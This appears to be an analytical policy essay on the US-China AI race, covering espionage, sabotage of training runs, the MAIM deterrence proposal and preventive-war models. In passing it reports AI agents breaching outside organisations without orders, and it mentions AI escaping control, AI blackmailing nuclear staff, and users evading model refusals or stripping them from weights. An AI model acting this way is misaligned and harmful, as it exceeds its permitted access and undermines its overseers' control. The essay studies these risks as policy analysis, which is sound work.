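There is no confirmed AI case, so the best evidence of what covert sabotage can achieve comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

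Estimates of the delay vary widely. In 2012 The New York Times reported that internal US government estimates put it at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence for any serious setback was circumstantial. Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period, and she thought the attack might even have helped Tehran by prompting it to protect its plants better. Experts disagreed even though international inspectors regularly visited Natanz and counted its centrifuges. No inspectors visit AI laboratories, so outsiders would have even more trouble measuring a delay there.

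A laboratory might also fail to recognise sabotage, because large training runs often break down for ordinary reasons and a subtle fault could look like one of these failures. But a government that wanted to deter its rival by threatening sabotage would need the rival to know who had caused the damage.

### Is the gray zone stable?

The events of 2026 suggest that spying alone does not push the two governments into open conflict. Within a month of the Justice Department seizing the Nanjing company's domains, and less than three weeks after the advisory on distillation, Trump received Xi in Washington and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government also has good reason to tolerate some spying, because it wants to continue its own.

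One way this could break down is if a country blames the wrong rival for an attack. In 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. AI will probably make such mistakes more likely. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. A company may notice when hackers use its online model, as GTG-1002 did, and can examine its records, but nobody else has such records when hackers run a downloaded model on their own machines. Investigators can also learn less about who carried out an attack when the tools used, such as Artex, are available to anyone.

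Doubt about the attacker can make leaders more cautious in quiet times but may make them less cautious in a crisis. If American engineers found Chinese software in a port's control system during a confrontation over Taiwan, they could not easily tell whether it was there to spy or to shut down the port, and the president might have only hours to decide. Access like Volt Typhoon's is therefore more dangerous than the theft of documents, even though it has so far caused less visible harm.

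AI agents acting on their own are a newer problem, because the gray zone depends on somebody choosing targets and limiting the damage. People still made the main decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can attack an outside organisation without orders. According to VOA, Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If a Chinese hospital found an American agent in its records, Beijing would have less reason than Australia, an American ally, to believe that it was an accident.

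Small acts can also build up until one side responds openly. The response need not be military, and China's threat over distillation suggests trade measures. Iran's case is more worrying, because Israel and the United States openly bombed Natanz in June 2025, about fifteen years after researchers discovered Stuxnet. Covert action may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but it did not settle the dispute over it. The comparison with China is limited because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons to deter an open attack. Between nuclear powers, the gray zone could last much longer, provided that neither side causes damage that is hard to reverse.

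### What it costs AI developers

In a 2024 study, RAND urged laboratories to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. It judged these measures feasible within a year, but warned that some of the protection needed against the strongest states did not yet exist. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the Financial Times that better security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks and tighten control over suppliers and staff. The Free Press Journal noted that this could slow development. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors, which is a good argument for requiring it of all of them, as the former deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger suggested.

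Spying also makes AI development more secretive. Anthropic limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders find it harder to judge how well it protects its models. On the day of the Financial Times report, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems. Each extra person with access is another possible target for spies. The laboratories could reduce the risk by having evaluators work inside the laboratories' secure systems, but they would have to trust people they did not choose.

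Secrecy also makes Chinese officials suspicious. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not claim that anyone had used the models against China. Officials who see a rival's models as weapons have a reason to spy on the laboratories that build them.

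The largest effect of copying and theft is probably to shrink the leader's advantage. A country whose laboratories are a year ahead may be only months ahead in practice if its rival can copy its released models, and hardly ahead at all if the rival steals the weights. Laboratories can protect against copying by keeping their best models private, but they would lose revenue and outsiders would know less about what those models can do. If Amodei is right about pacing, a shorter lead would also leave the United States less time to slow down and test its systems. People who want a slower race therefore have as much reason to care about the security of model weights as people who want to win it.

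## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for superintelligence?

Covert sabotage slows a rival only if someone carries it out successfully. The threat of sabotage might achieve more, with fewer drawbacks, if it persuaded the rival's leaders not to try for dominance at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Critics of MAIM mostly accept that governments would fear a rival's superintelligence, but doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone from building it.

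### Why rivals might hold each other back

The argument for deterrence starts from the claim that a rival has reason to stop a bid for superintelligence whether it expects the bid to succeed or to go wrong. A government that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sensors that find nuclear submarines, systems that track mobile missile launchers, and missile defences that stop any counterattack. Any of these could make the rival's nuclear weapons useless and give that government a decisive strategic advantage. If the government lost control of its AI, the rival would be in danger along with everyone else.

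*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a lead of a few months might be decisive because of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.

Their last premise is that AI projects are easy to damage. The largest data centres stand above ground, where nobody can currently defend them against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. Any government that bids for dominance must therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. In their view, MAIM needs no treaty and is already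 the default, as long as both sides recognise their position.

### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage against a developer's staff, phones and internal messages. The next is covert sabotage, in which agents might corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the model performs poorly and its developers blame bad luck. Stealing the weights is on the same rung, probably because it narrows the gap between the two sides, although it damages nothing.

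Overt sabotage means cyberattacks that the victim cannot miss, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. The next step up is physical attacks on these sites, which the three authors consider probably unnecessary. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

Most of the advice is about keeping a dispute from escalating. Each side should know the other's escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on one project for the start of a general war. Better cyber weapons would reduce the need for missiles. Developers should build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help a rival distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers, and AI inspectors might one day report a simple verdict without revealing secrets. Stopping chip smuggling would keep large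 amounts of compute away from groups that threats cannot deter.

The least intuitive advice from Hendrycks and colleagues is that both superpowers should leave their data centres vulnerable. The precedent is the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in which Washington and Moscow agreed not to shield themselves because a shield would have made a first strike more tempting. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but hope it will give both governments a reason to accept inspections, which could later support a firmer agreement.

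### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the victim's surviving missiles would destroy the attacker. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make this threat reliable, and conclude that MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. The table covers these seven and adds two, the timing of the response and its cost.

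| Point of comparison | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of the response | After an attack | Before the bid succeeds |
| Cost to the side that ignores the threat | Destruction of the country | Loss or delay of the project, at least at first |
| Red line | A launch, which is unmistakable | Gradual progress towards superintelligence |
| Warning | Visible in time to respond | Progress may stay hidden inside a laboratory |
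| Knowing who attacked | Usually clear | Often unclear |
| Ability to respond after being attacked | Very likely to survive | Uncertain |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| Control over the technology | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Built up over decades | Not yet widespread |

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) that much of this comparison is irrelevant. They argue that MAIM works by pre-emption, which they compare to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so a government need not survive an attack before responding. The victim also need not know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of losing the project deters it whoever is responsible.

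This answers two of the seven points well, though sabotage will not deter a developer who mistakes it for an ordinary fault. It also makes another difference more worrying. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the normal response. Mazarr works at RAND and co-wrote an earlier critique of MAIM there.

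### When would the threat work?

The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for superintelligence only if four conditions hold. The rival must notice the bid in time, and its sabotage must be able to stop the project. The bidder must believe that the rival would carry out the sabotage. A government that holds back must also do better than one that bids and risks sabotage.

The first three conditions combine into one number, *s*, the bidder's estimate of the chance of effective sabotage. Let *G* be the gain from a successful bid and *L* the loss if sabotage ruins it, with the status quo worth zero. The bid is then worth (1 − *s*)*G* − *sL* on average, which is less than the status quo when *s* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

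These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the gain and the loss are equal, so that *s* must exceed 0.5. Suppose also that the rival has a 0.6 chance of detecting the bid in time, a 0.8 chance of having the resolve to order the attack, and a 0.7 chance that its sabotage would work. Multiplying the three gives 0.336, so deterrence fails. If the other two numbers stay the same, the chance of detection has to rise to about 0.89. Improving either of the others alone would not be enough, because sabotage that always worked would raise the product only to 0.48, and certain resolve only to 0.42.

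The formula also shows why nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is less certain. If losing is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Similarly, in the nuclear case modeled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prize needed to justify a first strike grows with the damage that retaliation would cause. In the paper's AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate, because the model assumes that a leader who keeps control of AGI dominates every field. MAIM is meant to make up for this by threatening the project before it is finished, but a state would fear the loss of a project far less than nuclear retaliation.

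If sabotage only delayed the bidder, and the bidder lost a quarter of what success would bring, *s* would have to exceed 0.8 to deter the bid. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply, went further, arguing that a government that stops its own programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. *L* is then zero in the formula, and sabotage would deter only if it were certain.

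Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a government that races anyway. That government would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if it knew that those would provoke the strongest response. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn how determined it was. These benefits are plausible, but slowing a race and learning about it falls short of deterring it.

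The fourth condition offers an easier way to make the threat work. If holding back brings a reward worth 0.4*G*, such as access to shared technology or confidence that the rival is holding back too, then with *G* equal to *L* the bar drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and the original 0.336 is enough. If holding back instead probably meant losing the race and was worth −0.4*G*, the bar would rise to 0.7. Fear of losing control of the AI also helps, because it lowers *G*. With no reward for holding back, halving the gain while the loss stays the same lowers the bar from 0.5 to 0.33.

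Leaders do not decide by formula. They may be more cautious than it implies, or more confident that they can hide a project. The formula still helps show how much each objection to MAIM matters.

### Could a rival see the bid in time?

Detection is the weakest of the three numbers in the example, and several critics consider it the weakest part of MAIM. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies can track chips, compute and data centres much more easily than new algorithms, model designs or ways of using data. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

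Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage the project, or it might fail to notice a new kind of model until it was too late to respond. Each side would also know that the other might strike on a false alarm, which would give both a reason to strike first.

The two governments probably also have unequal chances of detecting a bid. Arnold thinks detection may be easier for China, because American laboratories are poorly protected and Chinese ones are closer to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. If China had a 0.9 chance of detecting an American bid and the United States only a 0.6 chance of detecting a Chinese one, Washington would be deterred in the example but Beijing would not. An American president would have little reason to accept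 such an arrangement.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal at least includes inspections. This is a fair defence against people who would prefer an unregulated race, but it does not show that the threat would deter anyone. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns about superintelligence, gives David Abecassis's own views rather than the institute's. He points out that the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but without inspections a government does not know when to carry it out. He sees one way round this, which is to threaten other targets until the rival lets inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which governments tend to resist.

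### Where is the red line, and how fast could a rival cross it?

A nuclear launch happens at a particular moment, but AI laboratories automate their work gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because no single step seems worth a confrontation.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. This is clearer than "superintelligence", but developers may approach it gradually. AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building new AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this as arguably an early stage of the process that could lead to superintelligence. An outsider could find it very hard to tell when people had stopped making the important decisions.

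In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and uncertainty about exactly when they would do so seems to make others cautious. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and a small act of sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far. The comparison with infrastructure is only partly convincing, because everyone can see that a power grid failure is serious, while two governments could look at the same laboratory and honestly disagree about whether its research was fully automated.

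Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Abecassis about speed. He cites the view that an intelligence recursion could happen too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. They say that most projections put it at months to years, which would give intelligence services time to act. If that proved too optimistic, inspections would allow the two sides to agree on an earlier line. Nobody has observed a recursion, so the evidence cannot settle the question. The speed matters a great deal to the worked example, though, because detection is useful only if it happens before the recursion finishes.

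Better algorithms also weaken deterrence over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that sabotaging big data centres would not stop improvements in software and chip design, which could eventually let developers train a dangerous model without a big data centre. Deterrence could therefore delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this view, since they want MAIM to hold for "some years" until governments can verify an agreement.

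### Would sabotage stop a large project?

Developers save copies of a model as they train it. If an attack corrupts a training run, they can return to the last good copy and may lose only the work done since then. Attacks on hardware also have limits, as Stuxnet showed at Natanz. A bidder could also spread training across several sites or put some of them underground. Mazarr doubts that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

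In the MIRI essay, Abecassis describes tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of governments and companies. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept going at a slower pace. He had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in any game. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a small number of games and depends on what the organisers and players assumed about sabotage. It does suggest a likely way for MAIM to fail, in which each side damages the other's projects and neither gives up.

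According to Hendrycks and Khoja, leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Governments could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting against these threats would take time and money the bidder needs for its research, and a sudden effort would warn its rivals. Their argument is strongest in the near future, while the best models still depend on a few enormous sites.

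Better protection could also make the regime more dangerous without making it useless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if laboratories became very good at stopping hackers, the threat would depend on missiles alone. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a decisive model at a particular site might fire on the site and risk nuclear war.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

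The threat of sabotage may be hard to believe because sabotage invites retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American data centre would have to weigh that risk against the prospect of American dominance, and might fear dominance less because it was less certain. MAIM could then fail because the threat of American retaliation had deterred the sabotage.

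Rendall and colleagues add that officials who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. The researchers think governments might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. Governments would therefore be most willing to act when they had the least time left to do so.

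Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence itself causes the danger of escalation. They argue that a government that tries to dominate all others is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. They expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about norms, but a threat needs to be believable before the crisis. Their comparison with Iran also leaves out the risk of nuclear retaliation.

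There is little sign that either superpower has adopted MAIM, and Mazarr sees neither government thinking in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, he writes, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. No understanding that Washington and Beijing had made public by early December 2026 limited AI research. The claim that MAIM is the default therefore looks premature. Either government might have secret plans for sabotage, but these cannot deter a rival that does not suspect them.

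### Earlier red lines or tougher data centres?

One critique, the MIRI essay, proposes keeping deterrence but moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in data centres. A rival can see factories and buildings far more easily than it can judge a model's abilities, and would have more time to respond. But governments would be holding back all advanced AI, including useful systems. In the formula, detection rises, but more of the bidder's ordinary economy becomes a target, and rivals may be less willing to go to war over a factory.

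Mazarr prefers the reverse, an approach he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, stay competitive, and disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack achieved little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose making the American AI industry more resilient to discourage conflict. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive option, in which the United States would hide its progress, harden its sites and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They admit this is risky, but do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines.

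The case for threatening sabotage depends on how suddenly superintelligence would give one side the upper hand. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. If so, sabotage would be a dangerous response to a manageable problem, and better-protected data centres would reassure both sides. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into dominance within a year, the same protection would help a government bidding for superintelligence to finish without being sabotaged. Each government would then have to trust that the other's protected laboratories were harmless.

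### What it would mean for AI developers

Under a working MAIM regime, companies would build their largest training sites in remote places and leave them exposed. Remote sites would suit training better than serving customers, who want quick answers from nearby machines. Wildeford and Delaney mention an agreement to make AI infrastructure more specialised. Separating training sites from those that serve customers would make inspections easier and reduce the chance that an attack on a dangerous project also shut down AI services used by hospitals or banks.

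Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to protect their models from terrorists, but their regime, MAIM, relies on the superpowers being able to spy on each other. The weak security that the Financial Times reported at OpenAI and Anthropic is roughly what MAIM requires. If the companies improve it, as many American officials would like, inspections would have to replace some of what rivals now learn by spying, and Chinese companies would have to admit inspectors too.

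The strictest limit would be on automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, so a ban would affect a central part of their business plans. Banning certain models would not be enough, because an AI system that writes good software can usually also help with AI research. Governments would have to restrict what the systems do, perhaps by requiring people to direct each stage of the work. Inspectors would then need to see laboratories' records as well as their chips.

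Such limits might give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this as a benefit but warn that a long standoff could also encourage governments to build AI systems designed to defeat a rival, which might be more inclined to seek power. They cannot say which effect would be larger. A government could reduce the second risk by keeping automated attack systems out of the regime, but the threat of sabotage would then depend on people who might act too slowly to stop a recursion.

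## Could the AI race itself cause a great-power war?

Supporters of MAIM want governments to threaten each other's AI projects so that nobody has to attack them. A government that feared domination might start a preventive war instead. The argument that AI could cause such a war rests on four claims: (1) advanced AI would shift power quickly from one country to another; (2) the declining country would see this coming; (3) the rising country could not convincingly promise to leave its rival alone afterwards; and (4) the declining country would therefore do better by fighting now than by waiting.

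### Why a weakening power might fight early

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have a reason to break it. Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006, showing that a shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows the other's strength and aims, as Patell and Guest point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026).

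In a simplified example, countries A and B dispute something worth 1 to each, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war. Today each has a 0.5 chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, and both would prefer an even split. But B is building powerful AI, so A expects its own chance of winning to fall to 0.2 next year. Fighting would then be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to B, which would accept no less in a deal, leaving A with at most 0.3. A is tempted to attack today because fighting now is worth 0.4.

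B could offer A 0.45 permanently, which would leave both better off than a war. But A has no reason to believe the offer will last, because next year B could get 0.7 by fighting and would want to renegotiate, even if B is sincere today.

In general, A has an incentive to go to war when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the fall is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. If A's chance fell only to 0.4, it could still get as much as 0.5 later and would do better to wait. The example leaves out concessions that B could make now and not take back, such as territory, which would make A more willing to wait.

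The rule also shows why nuclear weapons matter. If the two sides' combined losses from war would exceed the whole value of the stake, no shift in power makes war worthwhile, because a side's chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points. The losses from a full nuclear war would exceed the value of almost anything two governments could fight over. For AI to cause a preventive war between the United States and China, one of them would have to believe that it could attack without starting a nuclear war, or that its survival was at stake and the risk was worth taking.

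### Would AI bring a decisive advantage?

Fearon himself doubts that reaching AGI first would bring a military leap large enough to justify panic or pre-emptive attacks. In the Perry World House volume on the AGI race, he argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. To escape that danger, the leader in AI would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, in an operation nobody can test beforehand. The rival could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and choose its moves by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict. Even a perfect missile defence might not be enough, because a country could smuggle small nuclear devices across a border as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon worries more that AI will help terrorists and other small groups obtain weapons of mass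 destruction.

He admits that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the staff who run its nuclear forces. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine.

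Fearon has the better case for the AI systems that governments can foresee, because many of his countermeasures are simple and only a few of the threatened side's weapons need to survive. Patell and Guest also think a decisive strategic advantage would require many demanding technical conditions. Fearon's case is weaker for an intelligence far beyond any human's, because nobody has relevant evidence about one. Other analysts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

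People who urge the United States to race cannot easily dismiss the danger of war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, a rival would have a strong reason to go to war before the United States finished building it. If they are wrong, preventive war is less likely, but the main reason to race is also weaker.

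### Leaders act on what they believe

A government might start a war over an advantage that AI could never provide. Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study which conditions might tempt a government to attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sums up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". He warns that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI could become might also give leaders a reason to attack. Researchers differ widely on the overall risk. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette's work at the low end.

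In the example, fighting now is worth 0.4 to A. A later deal could give A as much as 0.6 if B's AI turned out to make no difference, but at most 0.3 if the shift happened. A should therefore attack only if it thinks the shift is more than two-thirds likely. Few leaders are likely to be that confident about a technology nobody has built, but a lower probability would be enough if A expected B to drive a harder bargain.

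China's beliefs matter most here, because the United States is ahead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that Beijing will follow American progress closely, since US laboratories probably cannot keep its spies out. If so, Beijing's fears should roughly match the real danger. But the paper also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model can grow into superintelligence. These doubts make an early attack less likely, but if they proved wrong, Beijing might recognise the danger late and have little time to consider anything except force.

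Another contributor to the Perry World House volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments must guess how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer a faster race in which each side could see the other's test results and roughly how much compute it was using. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that speed is dangerous in itself because it encourages companies to cut corners on safety.

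Kreps's remedy would help prevent wars that start from a mistake, but it would do less about the commitment problem. In the example, A attacks because it correctly foresees what will happen, and better information about B's progress would only make A more certain.

### Would an attack work?

A government that feared its rival's AI could attack the rival's data centres instead of trying to conquer the rival. This would do the attacker less harm than a full war but might achieve less. Suppose a successful strike keeps the balance at 0.5, so A can still get 0.6 in a later deal, and a failed one leaves A with 0.3. The strike then raises A's result by 0.3 if it works. If retaliation reduces A's result by 0.1, the strike is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above one-third. If retaliation reduces it by 0.2, the chance must be above two-thirds. If the reduction is 0.3 or more, no strike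 is worthwhile.

The earlier doubts about sabotage therefore apply to war as well. In the example, the more resilient AI industry that Frelinger and Mueller want would lower the chance that a strike succeeds, but it would not make B's promises more believable, so A would still fear what B might do later.

There is some reassurance in the historical record too. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but neither government attacked. By contrast, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the 2025 strikes on Iran hit countries without nuclear weapons. These are only a few cases, and none involved a technology that leaders thought might make their own deterrent useless, but they suggest that governments are much more willing to attack a weak rival's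 project than a nuclear power's.

A race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces. Officials who feared a disarming first strike, even wrongly, might be quicker to use their own weapons. A weaker nuclear power might let a machine make some of its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A race would also raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turned into a war.

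The AI race seems more likely to lead to war through a crisis than through a deliberate preventive attack. A preventive war requires leaders to be confident about the future and to accept a terrible risk in peacetime. In a crisis, they may think war is coming anyway, and the prospect of a stronger enemy next year gives them another reason not to back down.

### Why shared danger may not slow the race

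A country that does not want to fight can race harder instead. Many people hope that fear of losing control of AI would restrain both sides, as fear of nuclear war did. David Tan, a finance researcher, disputes this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two countries each decide whether to deploy AGI. *V* is what AGI is worth to the winner, π is the chance that it stays under control, *D* is the damage to each country if it does not, and *I* is the cost of the investment. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the choices are worth:

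- Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The damage term is the same in both lines, because an AI that escaped control would harm both countries whoever built it. The term cancels when a country compares the two lines, so the country deploys whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large the disaster might be.

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 20, π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and *I* is 8. Deploying is worth 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and letting the rival deploy is worth −20. The country expects to lose either way, but it expects to lose less by deploying, so it deploys. If *D* were 1,000, the values would be −192 and −200, and the country would still deploy. Tan calls the set of cases in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

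The result is different in Tan's nuclear standoff, because holding back keeps a country safe and is worth about zero. With the same numbers, and π now the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, attacking is worth −12, so neither side attacks. A larger *D* only makes them more cautious.

The contrast depends on Tan's assumption that a country's rival will deploy even if that country waits. If each side trusted the other to wait, the payoff from holding back would be zero in the AI race too, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND modelled the choice before a race begins, and found that cooperation can be stable when the cost of losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating risks from misuse or loss of control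 could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's result is therefore a warning about what happens once each government assumes that the other will go ahead regardless, but it does not show that the two governments already assume this.

In Tan's model, the country that is behind can only wait or deploy, so the model leaves out war. He expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while one side is far behind, but thinks that near the end a lagging country might rush to deploy an unsafe system. If that country had no system to deploy, an attack would be the obvious alternative.

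One of his remedies is a treaty that requires the winner to share the gains. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser about 42% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy too early. But the winner would have to hand over that share after it had become dominant, so the treaty has the same commitment problem.

### Can the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could make such a promise of restraint believable. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten another country's survival even if AI made this easy. They present it as self-interest, because a preventive war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

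They see two main obstacles. First, a penalty that looks large today may look small to a country that AI has made far more powerful. In the example, B gains 0.1 by breaking a promise to leave A with 0.4, so any penalty above 0.1 would make it keep the promise. If AI gave B certain victory at no cost, B would gain 0.4 by breaking the promise, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.4. Second, intentions change. A new president might not feel bound by an old promise, and the president who made it might become more ambitious once domination was possible.

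| Way to show restraint | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the country's reputation | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant country may not care, and its voters may not punish its leaders |
| Pay a cost that cannot be recovered | Spending money purely as a sign of good faith | An aggressive government would pay too, to avoid an attack |
| Post a deposit | Assets that the country forfeits if it breaks its promise | The deposit may be too small beside the gains, and governments have little experience of this |
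| Give up the ability | AI systems that refuse to help attack another country | Nobody can yet build these reliably or prove that no others exist |

Giving up the ability would reassure a rival most, and Patell and Guest suggest a modest start, which is to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the specifications developers already write for how their models should behave. But users can sometimes get models to do what their developers forbid, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Controls built into chips might be harder to evade but could take several years to develop. Making the limits permanent would also be risky, because developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals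 turn out to be wrong.

A promise would probably have to bind private laboratories as well as the US government, or Beijing might not believe it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassuring rivals who are unsure what AI can do or what Washington wants. Such rivals need only enough reassurance to make waiting look better than fighting. In the example, suppose A thinks the shift is 80% likely, above the two-thirds at which it would attack. If several measures together persuaded A there was a one-in-four chance that B would not exploit its lead, A's estimate of the probability of a harmful shift would fall to 60%, and A would wait. The reassurance would also need to last only until A expected to catch up.

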